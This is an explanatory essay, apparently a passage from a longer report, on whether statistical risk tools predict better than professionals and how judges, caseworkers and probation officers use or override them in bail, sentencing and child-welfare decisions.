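Private cars are moving towards the level of automation at which drivers' trust can do the most damage. S&P Global's analysts expect advanced Level 2 systems, which steer through cities and change lanes by themselves, to become the mainstream by 2030, with Level 3 remaining a slower-growing niche. Drivers using these Level 2 systems will have less to do but will still have to supervise just as much. General Motors plans to offer eyes-off driving in an electric Cadillac in 2028. If such a car works at motorway speeds on most of its owner's routes, and owners still keep their eyes on the road,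 distrust will be a much better explanation than it was for a system that worked only in traffic jams.

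## How good are actuarial tools, and why do professionals set them aside?

Nobody has good figures on how well Level 2 and Level 3 automated cars drive compared with their drivers, so it is unclear whether drivers lose anything by leaving the system off. Actuarial tools have a longer record, because researchers have been comparing the accuracy of experts and formulas on the same cases since the 1920s.

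### A parole board's tally

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces these comparisons back to 1928, when the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. He had the records of 3,000 people paroled from three prisons, and took 21 facts from each, such as the type of crime, the sentence, age and the number of earlier offences. Expert opinion determined which facts counted for or against a prisoner, and Burgess simply counted them up.

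A tally becomes a prediction when someone looks up how earlier cases with the same score turned out. In an invented example, a prisoner has 14 of 21 favourable factors, and 300 of the 400 earlier parolees with 14 factors completed their parole. The prisoner's estimated chance of completing parole is 75%, so a board that releases everyone above 60% would release this prisoner.

Three prison psychiatrists had also predicted how the prisoners would do on parole. They were slightly more accurate than the tally at predicting success, but much less accurate at predicting failure. They also left a sizeable share of cases undecided, whereas the tally produced a prediction for every one.

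Burgess gave every factor the same weight. Many later tools set the weights from past outcomes, usually through regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best fit the recorded results. Weights that closely fit one group of people also fit chance patterns in that group, so the formula does a little worse on the next group, and careful developers test it on new cases. This was a small risk for Burgess because he did not fit his weights to outcomes.

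A formula can also use clinical impressions. In 1941 Wittman published a 30-item scale for predicting how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some items were factual, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, while others were interpretive, such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Psychiatric impressions were more useful as items in the scale than as final judgments. Based on the figures that Grove and Meehl reproduce, the scale predicted the outcome correctly for about 81% of 343 patients, and the hospital's psychiatrists did so for about 45%.

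### Why a fixed rule can beat an expert

A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, but people don't always do so. In 1970, the psychologist Goldberg showed how much this matters, using 29 clinicians' ratings of whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, based on their profiles on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. For each clinician, he calculated the formula that best reproduced their ratings. Every formula matched the patients' actual diagnoses better than the clinician it imitated.

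A little algebra explains how a copy can beat the original. Treat a clinician's ratings as the sum of a rule and some departures from it. If the departures have nothing to do with the patient's true condition, then

$$r_{\text{clinician}} = r_{\text{rule}}\,\sqrt{s},$$

where each $r$ is a correlation with the true condition and $s$ is the share of the variation in the ratings that the rule accounts for. If the rule correlates 0.50 with the truth and accounts for 64% of the variation, the clinician's own ratings correlate only 0.40. The copy wins because it drops the departures.

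The clinicians didn't beat their copies, so whatever real insight the departures contained into particular patients was too small to make up for the inconsistency. Grove and Meehl describe the effect as small, but researchers have replicated it in 15 studies on various tasks.

The choice of weights matters less than one might expect. Grove and Meehl cite work showing that formulas with equal or even scrambled weights do remarkably well. Weights fitted to outcomes still gave the best results in their own review, but much of a formula's advantage over a person comes from applying any sensible weights the same way every time. Meehl compared this to a supermarket, where nobody guesses the total by looking over a customer's shopping.

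Practice doesn't seem to make people as accurate as formulas. In another experiment by Goldberg, judges learned immediately whether each of their judgements was right, for 861 trials, and still did not come close to the accuracy of a formula that added up four variables with equal weights. In the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, neither training nor experience made much difference to how experts fared against formulas. Most professionals also get far less feedback than Goldberg's judges did, since a parole board, for example, rarely learns what would have happened if it had released the people it kept in prison.

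### The comparisons so far

Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about 20 comparisons between experts and formulas. In all but one, the formula did as well as the experts or better. Meehl scored the exception in the experts' favour, but its statistics were inflated, and Grove and Meehl, citing a 1955 critique by McNemar, say it should have counted as a tie.

The standard modern source is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. The studies contain 617 comparisons between formulas and experts, on subjects including medical diagnosis, parole violation, job training and business failure. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. They were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the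 analysis.

In an earlier report on the same 136 studies, Grove and Meehl treated a difference in accuracy as decisive if it was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct predictions. By that standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly tied in the other 64. The experts therefore did about as well or better in 72 studies, or 53%.

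That share makes the experts look better than they were, because in most of the studies they had all the information that went into the formula plus some more. No study gave the formula an information advantage. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, for example, counsellors predicted the grades of new college students after reading test scores, a personality inventory and an eight-page personal record, and interviewing each student. The equation used only an aptitude score and the high school record. The counsellors and the equation were about equally accurate for women, and the equation was more accurate for men.

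When a formula and a clinician are equally accurate, the formula is often cheaper. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost taxpayers at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But Grove and Meehl concede that a $30 commercial computer report on an MMPI profile cost more than having a clinician interpret it, which took 10 to 40 minutes at $30 an hour.

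The 8 studies in which experts beat the formulas have no subject or profession in common. Grove and Meehl attribute these results to chance and the experts' extra information. That is plausible, but the 136 studies cover so many subjects that some have only one or two, and a small field in which experts really do excel could easily look like a chance result. Grove and Meehl were also committed advocates of formulas, and Meehl had argued for them for over 40 years.

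The psychologist Litwack has objected to the studies of violence and reoffending in particular. As Harris summarises his argument in *What Community Supervision Officers Need to Know About Actuarial Risk Assessment*, researchers can follow up only people who were free to reoffend. This group leaves out some people whom clinicians would have released and includes some released against clinicians' advice. The studies can't count clinicians' warnings about people who stayed locked up, so nobody knows how many of those warnings were right. The objection weakens the evidence on offenders, but it doesn't apply to studies such as Sarbin's, in which nearly every student eventually gets a grade.

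### Tools that leave the final call to the assessor

Structured professional judgement falls between a formula and unaided judgement. An assessor rates each item on a fixed list, then forms an overall view instead of reading a probability off a table. Harris instead distinguishes actuarial tools from structured guides by how their items were chosen. Every item in an actuarial tool has a demonstrated statistical link to the outcome, while items in a structured guide may be included because the research literature makes them plausible. By that standard Burgess's tally is a borderline case, since experts picked his factors.

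Harris describes a Canadian study that followed 188 men, nearly all with a violent conviction, for an average of 7.7 years after their release from federal institutions. The study compared five instruments by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen man who committed new violence had a higher score than a randomly chosen man who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

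| Instrument | Type | AUC for new violence |
|---|---|---|
| HCR-20 | Structured | 0.82 |
| VRAG | Actuarial | 0.79 |
| PCL-R | Structured | 0.76 |
| PCL:SV | Structured | 0.73 |
| VORAS | Actuarial | 0.61 |

The Canadian researchers concluded that "strict actuarial authority" was unfounded. But with 188 men, the gap between 0.82 and 0.79 is about what chance would produce. These figures also come from each instrument's total score, and adding up ratings is itself a fixed rule. The result therefore suggests that a list of plausible items can predict as well as a list that statisticians selected. It can't show that an assessor's overall judgment predicts better than the total score.

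Other studies in Harris's review favour actuarial tools. Among 215 sex offenders in Canada, actuarial tools predicted new sexual offences better than the structured instruments did, and among 315 mentally disordered offenders in Britain, the most accurate instrument was the one that used no subjective ratings. In another comparison, the actuarial tools performed better, but the differences were not statistically significant. Harris sees no strong case for unstructured judgement, and prefers actuarial tools to structured guides partly because they take less time. The PCL-R, for example, involves a three-hour interview.

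Even the better instruments are far from perfect. An AUC of 0.79 means that if we pair a man who went on to be violent with one who did not, the violent man will have the lower score about one time in five. The failures that professionals have seen in such tools are real.

### How often professionals use them

Several surveys found that professionals made little use of formulas when the choice was left to the individual. Eastwood and Luther's *What You Should Want From Your Professional* cites a 2009 survey in which 31% of 183 clinical psychologists reported using a mechanical method to combine information when assessing patients. In a survey of 830 psychologists in American prisons, few mentioned actuarial tools when describing how they assessed offenders' risk. A 1987 study found that physicians used an accurate instrument for predicting heart disease on only 3% of eligible patients.

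Uptake was higher where agencies made the choice. Harris reports that in a 2001 survey, about a quarter of American probation and parole agencies had not yet adopted standardised risk assessment, compared with 44% of organisations that treat offenders in the community. An agency can require its officers to fill in a form but can't make them trust the result, and Harris observes that faith in professional judgement is common even in agencies with up-to-date tools.

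Of these figures, the 3% comes closest to measuring disuse, because an accurate instrument existed for those patients. A psychologist among the other 69% may have had no validated formula for the question. The surveys are also at least 17 years old, so they can't be used to describe current practice, particularly in hiring, where software that ranks applicants has since become common.

### People who drop a rule after seeing it err

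Experiments can separate a lack of tools from a reluctance to use them. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five such experiments, mostly with students and online workers. In the first, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how MBA students had performed, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same eight facts about each applicant.

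Before the predictions that counted for money, some people saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results. Others made 15 forecasts themselves and saw how they had done, a third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

The model forecast better than people in all five experiments. In the MBA task, its forecasts correlated 0.53 with the real results, compared with 0.16 for people's forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it. Of the 741 people across the experiments who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts, 610 saw the model do better. Even they were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it work, although the difference was not statistically significant in one experiment.

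Confidence followed the same pattern. On a 5-point scale, the control group in the first experiment rated its confidence in the model at 3.04 and in its own forecasts at 2.70. People who had seen only the model perform rated their confidence in it at 2.49. People who had seen only their own errors rated their confidence in their own forecasts at 2.47, not significantly lower than the control group's rating. The researchers conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistakes.

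Some of that lost confidence was reasonable. Participants had read that "thoughtful analysts" had built a sophisticated model, then watched it miss. Its average bonus of $1.78 implies that it came within 5 percentiles of the truth in only about 18% of forecasts, and anyone who had expected more was right to trust it less. But participants' own forecasts came that close in only 14% of cases, so it was a mistake to choose them over the model because of its failures. People whose trust in a tool matches its performance can still make a bad decision if they never compare it with the alternative.

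*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) appears to show the opposite. Lay people in its experiments favoured algorithmic advice over human advice, while experts discounted algorithmic advice.

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Dietvorst's control group, who had not seen the model fail, also had more confidence in it than in themselves. Lay people may therefore begin with a favourable view of algorithms and lose it when they see errors. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people bet on the model more often when the alternative was a stranger's forecast than when it was their own, although this compares separate experiments. This matters for experts, who always have a forecast of their own to defend. In a 1986 study that Dietvorst and colleagues cite, people with more knowledge of a subject relied less on a formula and did worse as a result.

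Professionals can distrust a tool and still follow its errors. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, asked 694 French professionals who screen job applicants to compare two CVs, one of which clearly suited the job better. Some saw a recommendation from an algorithm, and others saw one from a human expert. The recruiters trusted the human's recommendations more, but they favoured the weaker candidate when the algorithm recommended that candidate.

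### The exceptional case

Professionals' best-known argument for setting a formula aside is that it can leave out important facts. Meehl imagined a sociologist whose equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stick with 84%, and professionals often feel that their own cases contain a similar fact.

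Grove and Meehl's reply amounts to the more-than-half rule for overrides. If experts were right in most of their disagreements with a formula, they would be more accurate than the formula overall. The comparisons show they aren't, so their departures from it must tend to be wrong.

The reply is largely sound but slightly overstated. In the 64 studies that ended in rough ties, the experts must have been right in about half of the disagreements. The argument also treats any disagreement as a departure from the formula, whether or not the expert had seen its prediction. An expert who has seen the prediction and rejects it for a stated reason may or may not do better than one who weighed the same facts differently.

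Grove and Meehl point out that two kinds of disagreement between experts and formulas are mixed together. Suppose, hypothetically, that an expert and a formula disagree in 30 cases out of 100. In 5 of them the expert knows a decisive fact and is right 4 times. In the other 25 the expert has merely weighed the evidence inconsistently and is right 9 times. The expert is then right in 13 of the 30 disagreements and the formula in 17. An expert who departed from the formula only in the 5 special cases would beat it by 3. Banning only those 5 departures would make the expert's record even worse.

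Grove and Meehl therefore suggest that professionals keep the right to depart from a formula but set a high threshold for doing so. They knew of no study that had tested this. Still, their explanation of why the broken leg is so convincing gives a usable standard: the fact should be easy to verify, and its effect on the outcome should be well known. Anyone can see the cast, and everyone knows it would keep someone from going to the cinema. If a form predicts that a defendant will return to court, an order deporting the defendant before the hearing meets this standard. A judge's impression that the defendant looked evasive doesn't, because the impression may be wrong and its link to missed court dates is unknown.

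### Group figures and single people

Many professionals object that statistics describe groups, while professionals deal with individuals. Grove and Meehl respond with the example of a patient who asks how often an operation succeeds. The physician recommending it replies that statistics are irrelevant because every patient is unique, an answer few patients would accept. The physician's own experience also comes from other people, but fewer of them, and it is less carefully recorded.

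There is a real problem behind the objection, because each person belongs to many groups with different rates. Meehl used himself as an example. At 75, he had a certain risk of dying within the year. Rheumatic damage to a heart valve raised that risk, and a daily five-mile walk lowered it. Each rate is correct for its group, but none is specific to Meehl. Choosing the narrowest group soon fails because it has too few cases. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, so Burgess's 3,000 parolees would average about three per combination.

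A score is therefore an estimate for people who share the facts on the form, and further facts can justify changing it. But a professional's adjustment deserves trust only if the professional knows how far to move the estimate, and the comparisons suggest that most don't.

Doubts about whether a tool fits the local population deserve more weight. A formula built in one city may be wrong in another, and a change in the law can make it outdated. Grove and Meehl argue that a formula with a 20% advantage could lose half of it and still match local experts, and that experts trained elsewhere face the same problem. But they say they know of no general evidence on how quickly formulas become outdated. They recommend checking a tool's predictions against a few hundred local cases, which a supervised clerk could do. Until an agency does this, its staff have a sound reason to trust the tool less than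 its published accuracy suggests.

### Autonomy, accountability and fairness

Eastwood and Luther list several other reasons why professionals hesitate to use actuarial tools, including overconfidence, ignorance of the research and the lack of a suitable tool. Professionals who have no suitable tool can't be faulted for not using one. Overconfidence is a mistake, at least for those who have never kept a record of their own predictions. Grove and Meehl think poor education is the largest cause of resistance, because many clinicians had never heard that anyone had compared clinical judgment with actuarial prediction.

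Grove and Meehl also suspect that professionals worry about their jobs and status. If two social workers with a formula could write the reports that now occupy twenty, the other eighteen have reason to worry. These worries are understandable, but they don't affect the formula's accuracy. Control also matters to people. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

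Accountability gives professionals a practical reason to avoid tools. In experiments that Eastwood and Luther cite, people rated doctors who relied on a computer aid as worse at diagnosis than doctors who relied on experience. A doctor who expects this may reasonably ignore the aid to protect their reputation, even though this is worse for their patients. The public may be less hostile than such doctors fear. Eastwood and Luther asked 404 American adults about a formula that would classify emergency patients with chest pain using 5 facts, instead of a doctor's assessment of up to 50. Even those who read nothing about the formula's benefits gave it an average satisfaction rating of 4.54 out of 7, slightly above the middle of the scale.

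Objections about fairness combine a bias against algorithms with a legitimate concern. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed online participants identical assessments of whether loan applicants would repay, attributed either to a statistical model or to a human analyst. Participants rated the assessments as less fair, less accurate and harder to interpret when they thought a model had made them. The gap widened when the errors were biased against women, and participants judged a biased human about as favourably as an unbiased algorithm. The lower accuracy ratings were mistaken, because the assessments were identical.

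But fairness also covers how an institution reaches a decision and whether the person affected can challenge it. Mok and colleagues suggest that people may care about this as well as about outcomes. A defendant can ask a judge for reasons but has no reasoning to contest when a score comes from an undisclosed formula. Burgess's tally would be easier to challenge than many modern systems, since anyone could check it by hand.

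Average accuracy can also hide unequal errors. If a tool is right for 85% of the three-quarters of defendants who belong to one group and for 65% of the rest, it is right 80% of the time overall. A judge could reasonably trust it less for the second group, and a court could reasonably refuse to use it for them even if its judges were no more accurate. Meta-analyses of overall accuracy can't settle this objection. An agency would have to record errors separately for each group, both for the tool and for the professionals it might replace.

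## What happens when courts and agencies put actuarial tools to use?

Researchers who compare formulas with experts usually have each predict the same cases separately. In practice, a judge or caseworker sees the score alongside the other information in the case and then decides. A formula can therefore predict better than professionals without improving their decisions.

An actuarial tool may fail to improve decisions because people ignore it, because they override it in the wrong cases, or because its advice is no better than what they were already doing. To tell these apart, let $V_0$ be how well decisions turn out without the tool, $V_T$ how well they would turn out if everyone followed its advice, and $V_H$ how well they turn out when professionals use it as they see fit. If $V_T$ is no higher than $V_0$, following the advice would not have helped. If $V_T$ is higher but decisions barely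 changed after the tool came into use, people ignored it. If decisions did change and $V_H$ is still below $V_T$, the overrides did more harm than good.

Researchers can estimate $V_0$ and $V_H$ by comparing cases before and after a court adopts a tool, or by showing the tool to judges in randomly chosen cases. $V_T$ is harder to estimate because nobody observes how detained people would have behaved if released.

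### A recommendation that Kentucky's judges set aside

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*. From March 2011 to July 2013, the score was the sum of points from yes-or-no questions about the defendant, with 0 to 5 meaning low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk and 14 to 24 high risk. In June 2011, a new law required judges to consider the score. It also recommended against making low- and moderate-risk defendants post money bail to leave jail, but judges could still do so if they gave a reason.

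*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examined more than a million Kentucky cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but pretrial release rose only slightly, and the change wore off as judges returned to their earlier habits. Missed court dates and crimes by released defendants also increased. According to a later brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the release rate would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. It rose by 4, and individual judges varied widely.

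The recommendations did have some effect. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared defendants on either side of the cut-off. After June 2011, a defendant with 13 points got the lenient recommendation and one with 14 didn't, although they posed nearly the same risk. The label judges saw also changed from "moderate" to "high" between 13 and 14 points, but it had done so before the law as well. Albright therefore subtracted the gap in bail decisions across the cut-off before June 2011 from the gap afterwards.

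Judges decided against money bail about 40% more often for defendants just below the cut-off, and about 50% more often across the low and moderate groups. Part of this increase came from judges who had previously ignored the scores and now had to look at them. Albright estimated that judges were already using the scores in about 80% of cases, and concluded that the recommendation by itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases.

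These figures are compatible with a rise of only four points in releases. They are relative increases in one type of decision, and dropping bail that a defendant would have paid anyway doesn't lead to an additional release.

Another Kentucky programme automatically released low-level arrestees without bail or a judge's decision. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, estimates that the programme cut time in detention by 43% and raised missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 points, but this could be due to chance. If judges had always followed the bail recommendations, the trade-off would probably have been similar but with more misconduct, because the recommendations also covered people at moderate risk.

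Kentucky's shortfall therefore comes mainly from judges who set the tool aside. How much benefit the state lost depends on how many missed court dates it would accept to keep fewer people in jail, and that can't be determined from the score.

### Following a recommendation to avoid blame

Judges may also follow a recommendation without learning anything from it. In Kentucky, the score was calculated the same way before and after June 2011, so the recommendation should have changed nothing if judges had used it only as information about risk. Yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points even for people with misdemeanour charges and no risk factors, whom any judge could see were low risk.

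Albright's explanation is that judges who follow the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant commits a crime. The data fit this explanation, but Albright did not measure judges' fear of blame. Judges would have behaved the same way if they had simply taken the recommendation as a statement of what the legislature wanted.

Elections also test whether judges respond to public pressure. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive partisan vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. The tool did not become more accurate during those few weeks, so greater trust in its predictions probably does not explain the change. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra compliance brought little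 visible benefit.

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts. Under pressure from heavy caseloads, the law and public scrutiny, the judges selectively cited scores in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. Court records do not distinguish a judge who relied on a high score from one who had already decided to detain someone and then cited it, so high agreement with a tool can overstate how much it influences decisions.

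### Most judges' overrides made things worse

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured whether judges improved on the tool when they overrode it at bail hearings. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city that was one of the first places in the United States to adopt a pretrial score. Judges there often overrode the tool's recommendation to release or detain, for both low-scoring and high-scoring defendants.

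A judge may override the tool because she wants to release more people than it would, or because she disagrees about who is risky. Only the second kind of override tests her skill at prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore measured what share of the defendants each judge released missed court or were arrested for a new crime. They compared it with the share that would have done so if the tool had chosen the same number of people to release.

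The comparison requires estimating misconduct among people whom the tool would have released but the judge detained. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants, and the lenient judges' cases show what happens when more of them are released. Suppose, hypothetically, that judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of the defendants below a certain score see misconduct rates of 12%, 14% and 16% among those released. Extending that trend to 100% gives an expected rate of 18% if the tool released all of them. If the defendants below that score make up four-fifths of all defendants, a judge who also releases four-fifths of defendants but has a misconduct rate of 20% is choosing worse than the tool.

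On average, the misconduct rate among people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the tool had chosen the same share of people to release. When they overrode the tool, about 90% of the judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by overriding at random.

The successful judges overrode the tool at rates similar to the others, for defendants who looked similar on paper, and had about the same experience on the bench, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Their advantage seems to have come from information that the tool didn't have. In a survey about money bail decisions, they gave much more weight than the others to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, and far less to demographic factors such as race.

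The less successful judges also relied too much on weak evidence, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. This did not detectably lower defendants' misconduct rates.

This is the clearest field evidence that people make poor decisions when they override a useful tool. It is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and its argument depends heavily on extrapolation, although other ways of extrapolating gave similar results. It also assumes that judges should care only about pretrial misconduct, which is reasonable for bail because the law there allows judges to consider a defendant's characteristics only if they bear on that risk.

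Angelova and colleagues review similar results from other fields. Hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations made worse hires. Measurable differences between patients did not justify most of physicians' departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. But physicians and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to take medication as guidelines recommend, and they may know something the guidelines leave out.

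### When the advice itself falls short

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, led to a different conclusion about pretrial scores. It used the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine risk factors, with weights based on an analysis of about 750,000 cases. According to Albright, more than 40 American counties use the assessment. In randomly chosen cases, the judge received the score and a recommendation either to impose cash bail or to release the defendant on a signed promise to return. In the rest, the judge received neither. The judge was free to choose bail or release in both groups.

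Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, analysed preliminary data from the trial and found that providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. It appeared to lead to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores. The recommendations also seemed needlessly severe unless one gives very high weight to preventing new crimes.

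In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues later compared the judge alone, the judge with the tool and the tool alone. They counted cash bail as correct only for defendants who would otherwise have missed court or committed a crime. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and the tool alone generally did worse than the judge with or without it. Dane County therefore fits the third explanation, because following the advice more often would not have improved the judge's decisions.

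This is compatible with the evidence from the mid-Atlantic city, because a tool can rank defendants well and still have a bad cut-off for recommending cash bail. Angelova and colleagues let the tool rank defendants and held the number of releases equal to the judge's. The Dane County analysis took the recommendations as issued, so it also tested the cut-off.

Suppose 15 of 100 defendants would commit misconduct if released without cash bail. A tool ranks those 15 as the riskiest but recommends cash bail for the top 40, so 25 of its recommendations are needless. A judge imposes cash bail on 20 defendants, 8 of whom would have committed misconduct. She makes 19 errors, because she imposes bail needlessly on 12 defendants and misses 7 who would commit misconduct. That is fewer errors than the tool's recommendations produce, but the tool would make only 5 if its cut-off were also set at 20 defendants.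 An agency that finds its staff outperforming a tool should therefore check the cut-off before discarding the score.

The Dane County results also come from a single county, where the judge may have been unusually good. Most comparisons still favour tools. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* that tools are generally more accurate than unstructured judgement, citing a 2025 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues of 31 studies that compared the two directly.

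But the average across tools is a poor guide to any one of them. British police forces use a checklist called DASH to ask victims about domestic abuse. Its designers meant it to structure a conversation, but officers' gradings now determine which victims get specialist support, and those graded medium or standard risk typically get little or none. In one study that Kent and colleagues cite, officers' predictions based on DASH were not much better than chance. If that result is typical, officers who followed the grading would still often send help to the wrong people.

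### Sentences that serve more than prediction

Virginia gives judges a risk score when they sentence people for certain felonies. Judges can depart from the recommendations that go with it. The state explicitly intended the score to reduce the prison population by identifying low-risk people who could safely serve a sentence outside prison.

The 2019 version of Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* found that judges responded to the scores, giving longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. It found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. The published version (2024) reports no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration.

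Viljoen and Vincent (2020), in *Risk Assessments for Violence and Reoffending*, a review of how agencies use such tools, cite an older and more encouraging evaluation. This 2002 study estimated that Virginia saved $1.2 million by diverting 555 people from incarceration, or about $2,160 per person. Diversion can save money on those people without reducing incarceration overall if other defendants' sentences grow longer, as they did for people with high scores.

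The result was disappointing mainly because of how judges departed from the tool. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score. Judges, however, continued their long-standing practice of treating youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less blameworthy. Stevenson and Doleac simulated strict adherence to the recommendations and found that it would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young.

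These judges predicted reoffending poorly when they overrode the tool. But sentences are also supposed to reflect how much punishment someone deserves, which a risk score doesn't measure. In such cases, following the tool would have served one purpose of sentencing at the expense of another. Bail judges can't justify departures that predict misconduct poorly on this ground, because their legal task is narrower.

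Careful thought about youth cannot explain all of the variation in Virginia. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* describes judges' use of the score as highly variable, and a survey found that judges were divided about whether to use risk assessment in sentencing. When one judge follows the score and another disregards it, similar defendants get different sentences depending on who hears the case.

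Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania and found that most judges ignored a new sentencing risk instrument, which some called "useless" or "a waste of time". Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms doesn't explain this. Legislators and the public had resisted the instrument for years, and the sentencing commission had altered it in response. Judges often received poor information about it, and counties differed in whether they ordered the background reports it was tied to. In its summary of the study, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that researchers often assume, without checking, that people rely uncritically on such tools. The interviews can't show whether sentencing would have improved if the judges had used the instrument.

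### When call screeners faced a wrong score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is the site of one of the few field tests of whether professionals override a tool in the right cases. Workers at its child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of neglect or maltreatment. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses records from several public agencies to estimate the likelihood of future harm to the children. When the score is high enough, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

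After the county introduced the tool, staff discovered that it had miscalculated some of its inputs because of a technical fault, so workers had sometimes seen wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault as a natural experiment, since they could compare the score a worker had seen with the score the tool should have produced.

Among calls that showed the same high score, workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the correct score was much lower, even when departing from it meant asking a supervisor for approval. Their decisions had changed when the tool was introduced, so they were not simply ignoring it.

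This is selective override, as in the earlier worked example about Judge Ortiz. However, the benchmark was the correctly computed score, not what later happened to the children. The results therefore show that workers noticed when a score did not fit what they knew about the family from the call and the records. They do not show whether workers can improve on a correctly computed score. Many of the scoring errors were also mild, so missing them often had small consequences.

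Selective use of the tool might nevertheless help children. In a randomized trial, Grimon and Mills gave some child-protection teams, but not others, access to algorithmic risk scores. Children had fewer hospital visits for injuries when the team had the scores. The scores appear to have helped by directing the teams' attention to other information in the report, and the teams did not simply do as the scores suggested. This is the most direct evidence in child welfare that a tool can improve outcomes when professionals are free to depart from it.

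### Probation officers who raise the risk

Probation and prison staff are often explicitly allowed to change a person's risk category. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016) studied the tool that US federal probation officers use. Officers changed the category in a minority of cases, nearly always to a higher one. These people then reoffended at about the rate their original category predicted. Guay and Parent (2018) in Quebec and Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) in Ontario also found that categories predicted reoffending less well after overrides.

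A preference for raising the category can be rational, since the override rule lets a small suspicion justify an upward change if missing a dangerous person is much worse than supervising a harmless one too closely. But the officer still needs some evidence about the particular person. If the people whose category went up reoffend no more often than others who started in the same category, the officers' suspicions carried no information. An officer who so strongly fears missing someone should then move the cut-off for everyone or leave it alone.

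### An assessment that nobody acts on

A correct risk rating can prevent crime only if someone acts on it. Viljoen and Vincent draw on two systematic reviews by Viljoen and colleagues to show that adopting a tool often has no clear effect. In the first, violence or reoffending fell after a tool was adopted in only 4 of 12 studies, two of which were randomized trials. The other eight found no significant change or mixed results. In two studies that covered ten sites between them, reoffending fell significantly at two of the sites. The second review found that pretrial detention fell after agencies adopted tools, especially for low-risk people, but the reductions were modest and many of the studies had serious weaknesses.

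A tool's benefit can be lost at any point between filling in the form and helping the person. The figures below come from separate studies that Viljoen and Vincent review.

| Step | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Completing the assessment | Most probation offices in one study completed 80% to 100% of required assessments, but one completed 42% because judges did not support the tool |
| Scoring it correctly | Of 97,000 assessments, 14% were missing too many items to be valid, and arithmetic errors put 9% of people in too high a category |
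| Using it to plan | 8% of case plans mentioned the risk assessment |
| Carrying out the plan | Staff followed the plan fully in 26% of cases |
| Updating it | Staff did half of the required reassessments, and 31% of those were copies of the previous one |

Losses at each step multiply. Suppose an agency completes 80% of assessments, 86% of those are valid, and it fully follows the resulting plan 26% of the time, regardless of what happened at the earlier steps. Then only about 18% of the people it supervises get both a valid assessment and the full plan based on it ($0.80 \times 0.86 \times 0.26 \approx 0.18$). Even if a tool improved every plan, its effect could be too small for an evaluation to detect.

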